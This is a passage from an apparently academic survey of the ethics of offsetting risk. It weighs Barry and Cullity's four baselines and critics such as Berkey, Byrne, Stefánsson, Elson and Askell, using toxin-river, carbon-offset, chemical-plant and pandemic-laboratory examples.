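The relevant probabilities are those supported by the evidence a person can reasonably be expected to have when she acts. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if a perfect ballistics expert could have predicted that the bullet would miss. By the same standard, Meg isn't reckless merely because a perfect chemist could have worked out whose glass her toxin would reach.

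### Four baselines

Barry and Cullity separate the good cases from the bad ones by measuring what Meg does against four baselines.

- The Standard Baseline is the prospect people downstream would face if Meg did none of the things in question.
- The Moralized Baseline applies when Meg already had a duty to do some of them. It includes the actions she owed and leaves out the rest.
- The Attributional Baseline applies when Meg might prevent someone else from imposing a risk. It leaves out that person's risky act as well as everything Meg does.
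- The Combined Baseline makes both adjustments at once.

Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin. The table gives the amount after Meg has acted and the amount on each baseline. The case in the last row requires the Combined Baseline. In that case, the people downstream have paid Meg to extract 100 units. She does so, pays Ned to stay at home, and takes one boat trip.

| What Meg does | Toxin afterwards | Standard | Moralized | Attributional | Combined |
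|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats and extracts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Extracts for pay, then boats | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Pays Ned to cancel, then boats | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Extracts for pay, pays Ned to cancel, then boats | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

Barry and Cullity's Principle of Aggregate Risk-Imposition, as Berkey reports it, requires that a set of actions impose no excessive risk on any person or group, whichever of the four baselines one uses. In the last three rows, Meg leaves the river 100 units above at least one baseline. Those 100 units amount to one expected death, which is far too much risk to impose for a boat trip.

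The same reasoning separates two kinds of carbon offset. Suppose a traveller's share of a flight's emissions is one tonne of carbon dioxide. She can offset it by sequestering, which means removing what her own action added, for example by paying for trees that will take up a tonne. Or she can offset it by forestalling, which means preventing a risk that someone else would have created, for example by giving households cleaner cooking stoves that emit a tonne less. Either way, the air ends up with as much carbon dioxide as if she had neither flown nor paid. But the Attributional Baseline leaves out the tonne that the old stoves would have emitted, so measured against it, the traveller who pays for stoves has added a tonne. Paying for trees leaves the baseline unchanged, because the trees take up gas that is already in the air rather than preventing anyone's emissions.

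Berkey notes that Barry and Cullity defend their baselines largely by appeal to intuitions about cases, and the Attributional Baseline depends heavily on the case of Ned. But Howard-Snyder's example of Franz, an SS officer, gives it some independent support. Franz can't excuse torturing a man by pointing out that Hans would have done it instead, so it would be strange if he could excuse himself by paying Hans to stay at home.

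### The criterion applied to the plant

A filter that removed as much of the pollutant from the town's air as the plant emitted would be a clear case of sequestering. None of the chemical plant's four offsets is a clear case. To apply the criterion, we can define one unit of risk as a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death for each neighbour. The emissions add one unit, and the tank, the flood wall and the deal with the competitor each remove two.

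The highway barriers fail on the Standard Baseline, because they do nothing for the neighbours.

The flood wall passes on the Standard Baseline because it leaves the neighbours safer overall. The Attributional Baseline makes no difference because the river is not a person. The wall could still fail on the Moralized Baseline if the town had already paid the operator to build it. The right comparison would then be with a town that has a wall and no emissions, and the neighbours would be one unit worse off than in that town.

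The figures are the same for the new storage tank, but the operator is much more likely to have already had a duty to replace the old one. The old tank exposed each neighbour to two units of risk. If one unit from the emissions is excessive without an offset, then two units from a faulty tank presumably were too, and the operator had to replace the tank whether or not it continued the emissions. In that case, the operator gets no credit for the replacement. It might get some if the old tank's risk was acceptable, perhaps because replacing the tank was extremely expensive.

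The deal with the competitor also passes on the Standard Baseline, but it fails on the Attributional Baseline. There, the neighbours would face neither plant, so the operator has added one unit of risk. This may seem harsh, because every neighbour is safer than if the operator had done nothing. According to Berkey, Barry and Cullity suggest at one point that forestalling might be justified when it is the only way to lower people's overall risk. But they also discuss a case in which forestalling lowers it, and say that this is not enough.

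A plant can be permissible even if its offset fails the test. The test rules out only excessive risks, so the operator could still argue that fertiliser and wages justify one expected death a year, but it can't count the offset in its favour.

### Berkey's alternative

Berkey agrees that Meg shouldn't take Ned's place on the river, but gives a different explanation. If extractors didn't exist, nobody would be allowed to go boating, because no amount of fun could justify an expected death. Ned plans to go anyway. If Meg could justify her own trip by stopping his, she would be using his wrongful plan to get a permission she would otherwise lack, purely for her own benefit. Other people's wrongful plans do sometimes give us permissions. A bystander may injure a would-be murderer to stop him, but the victim's interests justify this, not the bystander's.

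Now suppose that running an extractor costs $100 and that Ned would also cancel for $100. Meg could permissibly go boating whatever Ned was planning. On Barry and Cullity's view, paying him is still just as wrong as it would be without extractors, because the river is still 100 units above the Attributional Baseline. Berkey finds this implausible. He allows that paying Ned might be wrong, but thinks it would be much less seriously wrong. If Ned would cancel for only $50, Berkey thinks that paying him becomes more objectionable again, because Meg would be exploiting Ned's bad intentions to go boating at half price.

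His main counterexample combines the two methods. The river holds 1,000 units, and Meg has $100 to spend. If she spends it all on extracting, Ned goes boating too and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If she pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 removing 50 units, the river ends up with 1,050. The people downstream have a strong reason to prefer the mixture, and it costs Meg the same. But Barry and Cullity's criterion permits extracting alone and forbids the mixture, because the mixture leaves the river 50 units above the Attributional Baseline, which amounts to half an expected death.

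This seems to be a serious problem for the criterion. Barry and Cullity could perhaps reply that the people downstream are free to accept the mixture, and that a risk people accept for their own good is easier to justify. But this reply works only if Meg can ask them, and an emitter can't ask people who will live in 2150.

Berkey proposes that anyone who imposes a risk must spend at least as much as it would cost to sequester, or take back, everything they added. They must spend it on whatever mixture of sequestering and forestalling leaves the people exposed with the least risk. Under this proposal, forestalling can't justify the risk where sequestering is impossible.

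Suppose that a filter for the plant would cost $10 million a year and that the competitor would stay away for $4 million. On Berkey's view, the operator may pay the competitor, but it must spend another $6 million on filtering or on stopping other polluters, whichever protects the neighbours more. If no filter is available at any price, paying the competitor does nothing to justify the emissions.

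That last condition leads to an odd result. Suppose a third boater, Nora, would also cancel for $50. Meg can then do most for the people downstream by paying both Ned and Nora to cancel and extracting nothing. This leaves 1,100 units in the river, compared with 1,200 if she only extracts and 1,150 if she pays Ned and extracts 50 units. Under Berkey's rule, she should pay them both, provided she could have used an extractor for $100. If extractors don't exist, the same payments still leave 1,100 units in the river, but she may not go boating. Berkey can reply that when an extractor exists, Meg already has a permissible way to boat, so her permission doesn't come from Ned's and Nora's plans. That is a reasonable point about Meg, but it is harder to see why an extractor that nobody uses should matter to the people who drink the water.

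The rule is also very demanding when applied to the climate. Berkey assumes for the sake of argument that it is wrong to produce luxury emissions, those not required for basic needs, without offsetting them. Most people who produce them don't offset, so the cheapest offsets are still available to the few who do. Paying today's low price would therefore take advantage of other people's failure to offset. Berkey concludes that emitters should spend what sequestering their emissions would cost if everyone offset. He admits that this is hard to estimate but expects it to be far more than offset providers charge.

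### Killing someone and raising their risk

Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity are too strict about forestalling, while Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, thinks they are too lenient about extracting. Hill imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have already fired, each of which would have killed someone. You stand next to a crowd and fire recklessly because you are curious about how the gun works. You know that some people will die, but you leave the switch on long enough to save one person for each one you kill.

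The expected number of deaths is the same as if you had stayed at home. You also haven't stopped anyone else from shooting, since their bullets were already in the air. So the shooting seems to pass under the Standard and Attributional Baselines for the same reasons as Meg's boat trip, but it is clearly wrong.

Barry and Cullity could answer that flipping the switch is no burden to you, so you had a duty to do it anyway, and the shooting fails on the Moralized Baseline. Hill replies that flipping the switch on her extractor is no burden to Meg either, so her conduct would fail too. He accepts that conclusion willingly. In his view, Meg shouldn't create a serious risk for a small pleasure she could easily have had on another river.

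Suppose that both the extractor and the switch on the gun are so expensive to run that nobody has a duty to use them. This removes the dilemma but not the counterexample, because Meg and the shooter both pass on all four baselines, and the shooter is still a murderer. Barry and Cullity therefore need some other difference between them. One of Hill's referees suggested that each bullet kills a particular victim, whereas a boat's toxin mixes with everyone else's. Hill replied that the shooting would be just as wrong if the bullets merged in flight and separated again before landing.

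Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*, instead asks whether the person did the killing or only made it more likely. When Annie swapped the gunslinger's revolver for one with fewer chambers, she raised Ben's chance of dying from one in two to two in three, but she did not kill him. Suppose she then removes one of the four bullets, leaving three in six chambers, so that his chance falls back to one in two. If the gunslinger fires and Ben dies, Byrne holds that Annie has not wronged Ben, because his risk was no higher than if she had never got involved.

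In one case, Annie fires a bullet into the air and then prevents someone else from doing the same. Her bullet comes down and kills Ben. She has wronged him, and would have even if she had prevented four other shots. Byrne says the same about Annie boating on a lake that Ben drinks from. If he swallows toxin from her boat, she has poisoned him, even though she later filtered out as much as she put in.

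Byrne's tentative explanation is that mere risk is like money in a bank account. Suppose someone pays $1,000 into a charity's account, then hacks in and moves $1,000 out. Nobody can say that she enriched the charity, because the balance is the same as before and there is no further fact about which dollars were hers. Similarly, we can only say how much Annie changed Ben's total risk with the revolver, and she didn't change it. But when her bullet hits Ben, we can also say that she killed him.

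On this view, offsetting does not relax the constraint against killing. Byrne's claims are about whether Annie wrongs Ben, and he leaves open whether she acts permissibly, so he doesn't directly contradict Barry and Cullity. They could both be right, because Barry and Cullity ask whether Meg was reckless, which depends on what she could know beforehand, while Byrne asks what she did to the person who was poisoned. Because of a filter, the plant's operator might not have recklessly endangered the town, but the family of a neighbour who died of the plant's fumes could still have a claim against the operator.

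Byrne thinks that carbon emissions are like the revolver case, because the weather is so sensitive to small changes that there is no fact about whether a particular storm would have happened without a particular flight. On his view, a flight therefore only raises the risk of floods, and an offset can prevent it from wronging anyone. Caspar Hare objected to Broome's defence of offsetting with the example of Aggie, whose factory throws a barrel of toxic waste into a river. She later retrieves a different barrel, but the first one floats downstream and ruins Bertie's crop. Byrne agrees that Aggie wrongs Bertie, but he thinks the example is irrelevant to carbon because Aggie ruins the crop herself rather than only raising the risk of harm.

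The case of Annie also raises a problem for the Attributional Baseline. By taking a bullet, she prevents part of the risk that the gunslinger would have imposed. If we leave out the fourth bullet along with everything Annie did, the baseline is three bullets in eight chambers, or 37.5%, but Ben faced 50%. Barry and Cullity's criterion therefore seems to imply that Annie imposed the additional 12.5 percentage points of risk on him. If Byrne is right that she did nothing to Ben that he could complain of, the Attributional Baseline may apply only when the person who forestalls a harm would otherwise be doing a similar harm herself, as Meg does when she replaces Ned.

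It is often difficult to say whether someone has killed or only raised a risk. Byrne thinks that someone who slips a live round in among a gunslinger's blanks is a killer, but that a thief who takes a cyclist's helmet shortly before a fatal crash probably isn't. He suggests that the person who adds the live round creates a risk of death by a certain means, while the thief adds to a risk that already existed, but he can't say exactly how to identify the relevant means.

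### Does the offset have to come first?

Annie swaps the revolvers and then removes the bullet, but Byrne thinks the order is irrelevant so long as she does both before the gunslinger pulls the trigger.

Byrne supports this with a case in which two gunslingers will each fire once at Ben on the same day, using eight-chambered revolvers loaded with four bullets. If Annie does nothing, Ben has a 75% chance of dying by evening. She steals two bullets from the first gunslinger, which lowers the risk to 62.5%. He fires and nothing happens. Annie then swaps the second gunslinger's revolver for one with six chambers, and he shoots Ben. Judged from the start of the day, her two actions together leave Ben's risk at 75%, but Byrne thinks she clearly wronged him, because the danger from the first gunslinger had already passed and her reducing it could no longer offset the risk she added.

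Byrne compares this with a shop that has an honesty box. A customer who puts in $10 and walks out with a $10 dress has bought it. If she puts in $10 on Monday without taking anything, then takes a dress on Friday without paying, she has made a donation and committed a theft. He isn't sure why the gap in time matters, in the shop or with the gunslingers. But if he is right, a company can't offset a new risk by having reduced dangers that have already passed, and it can't make up for running a hazardous process this year by adding safeguards next year.

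Carbon leaves more time, because emissions take years to affect the climate, but trees usually absorb the gas some time after the traveller has flown. Barry and Cullity estimate the harm from this delay using Broome's figure for one person's lifetime emissions, about six months of life lost in total, which assumes that the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If a person emits for 75 years and each offset takes effect a year late, each year's emissions do harm for one year instead of a thousand, and the total falls to about four hours. For comparison, Barry and Cullity calculate that 50 years of driving in the United States takes an expected 80 hours of life from pedestrians under 20.

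That estimate assumes that the carbon never returns to the air. Baras argues that with trees it usually does. Fossil carbon would otherwise have stayed underground for 100 to 200 million years on average, while trees rot and release most of their carbon within a century or so. If the harm is proportional to the time the gas spends in the air, a tree that holds it for 100 years out of 1,000 leaves nine-tenths of the harm in place. In Barry and Cullity's calculation, the remaining loss is then more than five months of life rather than four hours. Someone would have to keep replanting for a thousand years to reduce the loss to four hours.

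Baras argues that emitting and offsetting never has the same net result as not emitting. He says that people who fly encourage others to do so, which standard calculators don't count, and that even a temporary rise in emissions speeds up warming and leaves less time to adapt. Some offsets also fail to deliver the reductions they promise. Buyers can avoid delay by paying much more. Baras found Lufthansa offering an immediate reduction for €770 a ton and one ten years later for €20.

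He accepts that buying enough extra offsets could in theory solve all of these problems. His "never" therefore applies to the offsets people actually buy and the amounts they buy, and doesn't refute Barry and Cullity's claim about what sufficient sequestering at the right times could achieve. But his argument does mean that a traveller who matches one calculated tonne with one tonne of tree planting has probably not met Barry and Cullity's condition.

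### Is the net result all that matters?

Baras's other objection is that emitting and offsetting would be worse than not emitting even if the net result were identical. Part of his case is that someone who stays at home can be fairly sure of adding nothing, while someone who flies and offsets might add a great deal. Lara Buchak argues that we don't know how much risk future people would be willing to take, so it would be unfair not to be cautious on their behalf. If she is right, an expected total of zero isn't good enough. Again, though, one can buy more offsets until even a cautious person would be satisfied.

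Extra offsets can't solve the problem of personal involvement. Baras imagines that many people are secretly adding small amounts of a toxin to a reservoir, and that the people who drink from it will suffer terribly. He thinks it is much better to add no toxin than to add some and then take the same amount out, because adding it makes you part of a harmful scheme. Cullity objected that greenhouse gases are different, since they harm people only indirectly and are mostly by-products of useful activities. Baras replied by imagining a reservoir in which carrots, normally harmless, set off a reaction. Two carrots in every three make the water more toxic, and the third makes it less toxic. He thinks throwing in a carrot for fun and taking out another is no better than doing the same with a toxin.

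Barry and Cullity can accept much of this. They allow that Meg may be doing something worse than Peg, because she joins in with the boaters whose pollution harms people. They claim only that she adds no risk. It is also unclear how much personal involvement matters. Ron Aboodi and David Enoch suggested to Baras that someone might buy so many offsets that the air ended up cleaner than if she had never emitted. Refusing to emit would then look like a concern for keeping her own hands clean. Baras concedes that emitting and offsetting is better when the improvement is significant. Personal involvement could still decide the matter when the amounts emitted and offset are about equal and the emissions are easy to avoid, as when someone flies for fun.

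Baras also objects to offsets that pay people to do what they should have done anyway. He compares two ways of offsetting toxin you added to the reservoir, extracting it yourself and paying another polluter to stop. If you extracted it, he thinks you should feel guilty about the people who fall ill but wouldn't have to compensate them. If you paid the other polluter, he thinks you would have to contribute to their compensation, because the polluter's stopping counts as more his doing than yours.

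The claim about extraction is doubtful. Suppose your toxin was bright blue and a doctor finds it in a patient's blood. It would be hard to tell the patient that you owe her nothing because you removed some colourless toxin that would have reached somebody else. Byrne's view of the lake fits this case better. The comparison still gives some support to the Attributional Baseline, since you seem to owe the patient at least as much after paying someone else to stop as you do after extracting.

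But Baras's reason covers fewer cases than the baseline does, because it applies only when the other person had a duty to stop. Berkey's complaint about exploiting wrongful intentions has the same limit. A poor family that cooks on a smoky stove because it has no other is doing nothing wrong. A traveller who buys the family a cleaner stove isn't exploiting anyone's wrongdoing or paying anyone to do their duty. Barry and Cullity would still deny her credit for the smoke she prevents, and here they need a better argument than the example of Ned.

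## Must the people protected be the people endangered?

Suppose an action raises the risk of dying by one percentage point for each person in a group of 100, and lowers it by one percentage point for each person in another group of 100. On average, one more person dies in the first group and one fewer in the second, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. The members of the first group still have a complaint, because each of them is more likely to die and gets nothing in return. The second group has good reason to welcome the action, but its benefit does not answer their complaint.

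Barry and Cullity illustrate the complaint with Meg's neighbour Greg. He takes his motor boat out on the same river as Meg but runs his toxin extractor in a different one. Everyone downstream on the first river is now more likely to fall ill, and it isn't clear how he could justify this to them by pointing to the people he protects on the second.

People can have two complaints about an action like this. Beforehand, everyone in the first group can complain that it worsened their prospects. Afterwards, anyone who died because of it would have a further complaint, that they would otherwise have lived. In Greg's case, both complaints apply. But when nobody can tell in advance who will lose and who will gain, someone can have the second complaint even though nobody had the first. Much of the debate about carbon offsets is about which complaint matters.

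### Stefánsson's argument

Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?* (2022), begins by comparing the cost of offsetting with the cost of saving lives through a malaria charity. An average American emits about 1,200 tonnes of greenhouse gas in a lifetime, and the cheapest offsets he cites would cover that for $6,000. On Broome's estimates of the harm, this would save between six months and seven years of life in total, spread thinly over billions of people. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, put the cost of saving one life through a malaria charity at $3,000 to $5,000. Most people who die of malaria are small children, who would typically gain more than 57 years each. The same $6,000 would therefore save one or two lives, and many times more years of life than offsetting would. The gap is wider still at the prices of most serious offset providers, who charge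 about three times as much per tonne.

Broome accepted that offsetting is a poor way to do good but thought that emitters should do it anyway. He argued that emissions harm people unjustly, and that we normally may not act unjustly for the sake of a greater good. He held that we owe particular people a duty not to harm them, and that offsetting meets this duty because those who offset harm nobody.

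Stefánsson argues that offsetting can't meet the duty if it is owed to particular people, because I can't do what I owe you by harming you and protecting your friend. The weather is so sensitive to small changes that a flight might cause one storm while the offset prevents another, and the two storms would hit different people. Offsetting in advance doesn't help either. He imagines a baby who offsets a lifetime of emissions and goes for a Sunday drive twenty years later. The air contains less greenhouse gas than it would without the offsets, but the drive could still cause a storm that harms someone.

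He concludes that our reason to offset is almost entirely a reason to do good, and that a malaria charity does more good for the money than offsetting. He takes the emissions as given, so he isn't claiming that a donation would make the flight permissible.

Stefánsson rejects the reply that people who damage the atmosphere should repair it, just as people who break something should fix it. If I break Abel's window, he argues, I have to mend it because it is Abel's, but the atmosphere has no such claim on me. The person with a claim is whoever loses a house or a leg in the storm, and an offset doesn't restore the house or the leg.

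Stefánsson grants that an offset might cancel the expected harm to each person, but he thinks this gives us only a weak reason to buy it, because each person's share is tiny. Yet if tiny shares make it unimportant to remove the risk, they also seem to make it unimportant to avoid imposing it, and emitting would hardly be an injustice. To reject that conclusion, he has to say that the injustice lies mainly in the actual harm to whoever the storm hits.

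Stefánsson also allows an exception. You are about to go for a drive when you see your neighbour about to take the same route in a similar car, and you pay him to stay at home. The harm you prevent may be the very harm you would otherwise have added. But this closely resembles Meg paying Ned to stay off the river, which Barry and Cullity don't think avoids imposing risk. They accept some offsetting by sequestering, where Stefánsson thinks the victims are different people, and reject offsetting by forestalling even where the victims would be the same. Very few offsets would pass both his test and theirs.

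### Changing who is harmed

Barry and Cullity reply that one of Stefánsson's claims is ambiguous. Emitting and offsetting makes it likely that somebody will suffer who would otherwise have escaped, but it doesn't follow that it makes any particular person more likely to suffer. Similarly, somebody is certain to win a raffle, although no ticket holder is likely to. Shaking the lottery bag almost certainly changes who loses, but everyone's chance of losing stays the same. Barry and Cullity think that a traveller who buys enough offsets at the right times also leaves everyone's risk unchanged. Greg's case is different because anyone can say beforehand which river he has made more dangerous.

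Much of what we do resembles shaking the bag. Pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing, like the trip for milk, probably changes who has an accident later on. Stefánsson considers a similar example, going for a walk, and answers that we can be more confident that emitting and offsetting harms someone than that going for a walk does. But we can be 99% sure that shaking the bag changes the victim, so his answer seems to commit him to objecting to that too. Barry and Cullity allow that shaking the bag might be objectionable as a way of playing God, but say that making someone's prospects worse gives rise to a further and more serious complaint.

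They also answer the comparison with malaria. If you can do something either dangerously or safely, you can't justify doing it dangerously by giving the money you saved to charity. Someone determined to fly should therefore offset. But she still has to explain why she didn't find some other way to enjoy herself and give the money she saved to charity.

Barry and Cullity acknowledge that their defence relies on our ignorance. If forecasters could tell the traveller that her flight would endanger one coast and her trees would protect another, she would be in Greg's position, even though nothing about the flight or the trees had changed. They accept this because they judge recklessness by the evidence a person should have had. By that standard, an operator whose pollution settles near the chimney cannot plead ignorance of who will breathe it, because it can find out from a map.

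### Two bags

Stefánsson and Willners answered in *Why Offsetting Is Not Like Shaking a Bag* (2023) by replacing the lottery bag with two bags, in a passage that Elson quotes in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (2024). The bags contain identical sets of balls, most of them representing the people of the world and the rest blank. A person whose ball is drawn from one bag suffers a harm, and a person whose ball is drawn from the other receives a benefit. Drawing from both leaves the expected total of harm unchanged, but the same person is extremely unlikely to be drawn twice. Stefánsson and Willners think we have a strong moral reason not to draw.

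In the original lottery, somebody was going to suffer whatever you did. With two bags, nobody suffers from the draw unless you put your hand in, and an emitter who could have stayed at home seems closer to the two-bag case. This difference matters to anyone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

In *Another Shake of the Bag*, Barry and Cullity (2025) reply that their critics have mistaken the point of the original example, which illustrates the difference between changing who is harmed and worsening someone's prospects. Showing that emitting and offsetting changes who is harmed doesn't show that it worsens anyone's prospects.

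Whether drawing from both bags worsens anyone's prospects depends partly on what the benefit is. If people drawn from one bag get a broken leg and people drawn from the other get money, a person could reasonably refuse to take part. If those drawn from the second bag are instead spared a broken leg they would otherwise have suffered, everybody's chance of a broken leg stays the same. Elson reads the case this second way and thinks everyone could reasonably accept the draw, because everyone is in both bags and nobody's risk goes up. They could not reasonably accept a draw from the harm bag alone for somebody else's pleasure.

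### Offsets that protect the right people

An offset may remove some of the risk an emitter has imposed on a person, even if it doesn't remove all of it. In *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022), Kritika Maheshwari distinguishes general duties not to risk harm from specific duties. She argues that if emitting and offsetting satisfies even some of the specific duties we owe to others, we have stronger reasons to offset than to give to a more effective charity.

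A flight might add to the risk of flooding at a woman's house for the rest of her life, while the trees planted to offset it take twenty years to have much effect. The trees do little for her in those years but protect her afterwards, whereas a donation to a malaria charity would never protect her. Similarly, someone who can repay only half of a debt still has a reason to pay the creditor rather than a good cause. This argument for offsetting rather than donating is good if we owe it to people to keep their risks down. It is less convincing if we owe it to them not to cause the flood that ruins them, because a smaller chance of a flood is no help to someone who has already lost her house.

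Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, agrees with Stefánsson and goes further. He thinks doing more good can sometimes take priority even when an offset would protect exactly the people endangered. In his example, Jennifer relaxes by driving a car that gives off a mildly carcinogenic gas. Over a year, she drives through a wealthy neighbourhood five times, which raises each resident's risk of cancer by about 1 in 10,000. For $1,000, she could remove as much of the gas from the neighbourhood as she released. She could instead use the money to remove the same amount from a poor neighbourhood with much higher exposure, or give it to a malaria charity.

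Berkey thinks either alternative would be better than cleaning the wealthy neighbourhood's air. Jennifer has wronged its residents, but they are still unjustly advantaged overall, which weakens their claim to her limited resources. She probably owes them an apology anyway.

The size of the risk may influence our judgement here as much as the residents' wealth does. If 100 people live in the neighbourhood, cleaning its air prevents one-hundredth of a cancer case on average. The same $1,000 given to a malaria charity saves between a fifth and a third of a life, by GiveWell's figures. If Jennifer had run over a rich man and broken his legs, we would find it much harder to accept that she could give his compensation to charity.

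Berkey's argument also helps the operator of a dangerous plant less than the operator might hope. Jennifer has no good justification for her drives, and sending the money where it does the most good doesn't give her one.

### Shifting a tornado

Elson tests the complaint about actual victims by imagining that we know exactly what a return flight from London to Montreal would do.

| Choice | Jessica, 2027 | Sumaiya, 2057 | Alex, 2087 |
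|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | Safe | Tornado | Safe |
| Fly without an offset | Tornado | Safe | Tornado |
| Fly and offset | Tornado | Safe | Safe |

The offset brings the number of tornadoes back to one, but the victim is now Jessica rather than Sumaiya. If Teresa pulls the tail of Elson's cat, she can't make up for it by paying a friend not to pull another cat's tail. Elson has to explain why Jessica's case is different.

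Part of his answer is that nobody could have known that Jessica would be the victim. He imagines learning that the air-conditioning unit over one seat in his classroom is about to explode, and that saboteurs will injure everyone if he gives any warning. If he knows which unit it is, asking a student to move into the seat below it is unjust. If he doesn't, shuffling the seating leaves everyone's risk the same, and he thinks the student who gets hurt has no claim of injustice.

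He also answers that tornadoes have no natural distribution to disturb, because everyone's driving, shopping and breathing already help to determine where they strike. Similarly, if the class were already playing musical chairs, stopping the music would be no more natural than letting it play. Replacing a car with a bicycle also shifts harms, since a factory has to make the bicycle. If shifting harms were always unjust, many ordinary ways of cutting emissions would be unjust.

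Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, thinks our ignorance makes matters worse, because Jessica can never get redress. He is right that ignorance alone is no excuse. A man who throws bricks off a bridge into fog is still to blame, even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. But Elson appeals to ignorance only where everyone's risk is unchanged, and the man on the bridge raises the risk to everyone below.

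Mintz-Woo also argues that not emitting is the obvious default, just as someone who can't decide whether to buy a lottery ticket should keep his money, even though he has been spending money all his life. Many deontologists would add that a traveller does harm by flying but at most allows it by staying at home. Elson has more difficulty answering this point. He can say that staying at home also changes where tornadoes strike, but a defender of the doctrine may still object that the flight foreseeably adds to the risk. The offset meets that objection only if we judge the flight and the offset together.

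To deal with the bicycle, Mintz-Woo suggests that shifting harm can be acceptable when it reduces the total, but not when it leaves the total the same. This would allow replacing the car but not flying and offsetting. He describes this distinction as perhaps more of a tie-breaker than a decisive objection, and a traveller could apparently satisfy the simplest version of it by buying 10% more offsets than she needs. That version would also permit Greg to put 100 units of toxin into one river if he took 101 out of the other. Mintz-Woo leaves room for separate constraints on how we may reduce harm, and protecting Greg's victims would require one.

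Elson and Mintz-Woo also disagree about timing. Elson concedes that if offsets predictably take effect later than emissions, they could be unjust to people who live earlier. He doubts that the timing clearly differs in practice, because buying one ticket or one offset mostly works through market signals, which take time. Mintz-Woo replies that pricing software can respond to demand for a flight almost immediately, whereas trees take decades to absorb the carbon. Barry and Cullity assumed a delay of one year when they estimated the remaining harm at four hours of life. If the average delay were 50 years, the same calculation would give about nine days, and the people alive in those 50 years would bear the loss. That is still small for a lifetime of emissions, but those people would be in the same position as the people along Greg's first river.

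### When one catastrophe would strike everyone

A storm hits some people and misses others, so an offset may protect different people from those endangered. A catastrophe that killed everyone would remove that difference, which makes the identity objection much weaker. This conclusion is an inference from a debate about storms and rivers.

Suppose a laboratory's experiments add 1 in 10,000 to this year's chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. The laboratory also develops a treatment that takes 1 in 10,000 off the chance that some other pandemic kills everyone this year. Stefánsson's argument works only if the harm caused and the harm prevented would fall on different people. Here both would fall on the same eight billion people, so nobody is in the position of the first group of 100. Mintz-Woo suggests in a note that a person may reasonably give more weight to a new risk than to an equal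 chance of benefit, but he thinks this would be hard to apply if exactly the same outcomes became both more and less likely. Berkey's reason for spending the money elsewhere also weakens, because the treatment protects the poorest people along with everyone else.

The risks cancel in this way only if the same people are exposed at the same time. If the experiments are dangerous now and the treatment won't be ready until 2060, people who die before then bear the risk and never get the protection. The same is true of everyone outside rich countries if only rich countries can afford the treatment. The experiments may also cause smaller accidents. A leak that kills 300 people in the nearest town could be far more likely than one that kills everyone, and a treatment for some other disease wouldn't offset that risk.

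Even when the risks cancel out for each person, the treatment protects people from other pandemics but not from one the laboratory causes. If the laboratory's pathogen escaped, it would kill people who might otherwise have lived. On Byrne's view of killing, lowering their other risks would not cancel that wrong. Everyone can also object beforehand that the laboratory could have developed the treatment without running the experiments, leaving each of them safer.

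## Can grave wrongs and catastrophic risks be offset?

If a donation can make up for a flight, a large enough donation might make up for a murder. Scott Alexander explored this idea in *Ethics Offsets* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He saw nothing wrong with a traveller paying to clean up the carbon from her flight. He found it weird but ethical to eat meat while paying for advertisements that promote vegetarianism. By the estimates he used, $10 to $50 turned one person vegetarian for a year, so giving $1,000 would spare 20 to 100 times as many animals as giving up meat himself.

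Then he imagined a millionaire who wants to kill a man he dislikes. Alexander put the cost of saving a life through a global health charity at $3,340, and multiplied it by 100 to be safe. If the millionaire gives away $334,000 and commits the murder, more people are alive than if he had done neither. He can also pay for side effects such as wasted police time. The best objection Alexander could find was that the murderer breaks a rule that less scrupulous people might then break without paying, and he suspected that money could make up for that too. He didn't consider the victim's complaint that none of this money does anything for him.

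Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, points out that the reasoning behind offsetting is hard to limit to cases where the good done is of the same kind as the harm. Suppose eating a steak causes 10 units of expected harm, and giving $50 to an animal charity does 50 units of good. If the surplus makes the steak permissible, then giving $30 to a charity for humans should too, if it also does 50 units of good. The reasoning also puts no limit on the size of the harm. Askell thinks that in practice we can offset trivial wrongs at most. The graver the act, the less likely it is that committing it and paying is the best option available. A society that accepted such payments would be terrible to live in, and people who got into the habit would usually do less good overall. But these reasons depend on how the world happens to be, and Askell thinks anyone who judges acts only by their harms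 and benefits should be troubled that nothing firmer rules out offsetting a grave wrong.

Alexander answered her in *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) by arguing that whether a wrong can be offset depends on its kind rather than its size. People can make up for making the world worse by improving it elsewhere, but not for breaking a moral rule that a community relies on. He would accept a power plant that emitted a million tons of carbon a year and prevented 1.1 million tons elsewhere, but not spitting in a stranger's face and paying to prevent another spitting, although the spitting does far less harm. His verdict on the power plant assumes that emitting carbon breaks no moral rule. Broome, who calls emissions unjust, would reject that assumption. A chemical plant whose fumes kill its neighbours presumably does break a moral rule. Alexander also makes an exception when the benefit is enormous,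 as with a murder that cured all cancer forever.

Foerster (2019), in *Moral Offsetting*, distinguishes offsetting the wrongness of an act from offsetting the blame for it. A good act offsets the wrongness of a bad one if the bad act would be wrong alone but the two together are permissible. It offsets the blame if doing both makes someone no worse a person than doing neither. Foerster argues that under Kant's moral theory, intentionally harming others can't be offset, because the duty not to do it applies on every occasion, though he doesn't say which moral theory is true.

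Blame is easier to offset. Foerster's example is Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities. If Jeff also gives a kidney to a stranger, and even 5% of his motive is concern for others, the praise he earns probably outweighs the blame for eating meat. If he only wants to keep his own record clean, he earns no praise. But even a murderer who redeemed his character in this way would still have done wrong. The operator of a dangerous plant likewise needs more than a good character, because he has to show that running the plant is permissible.

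### From a paper cut to murder

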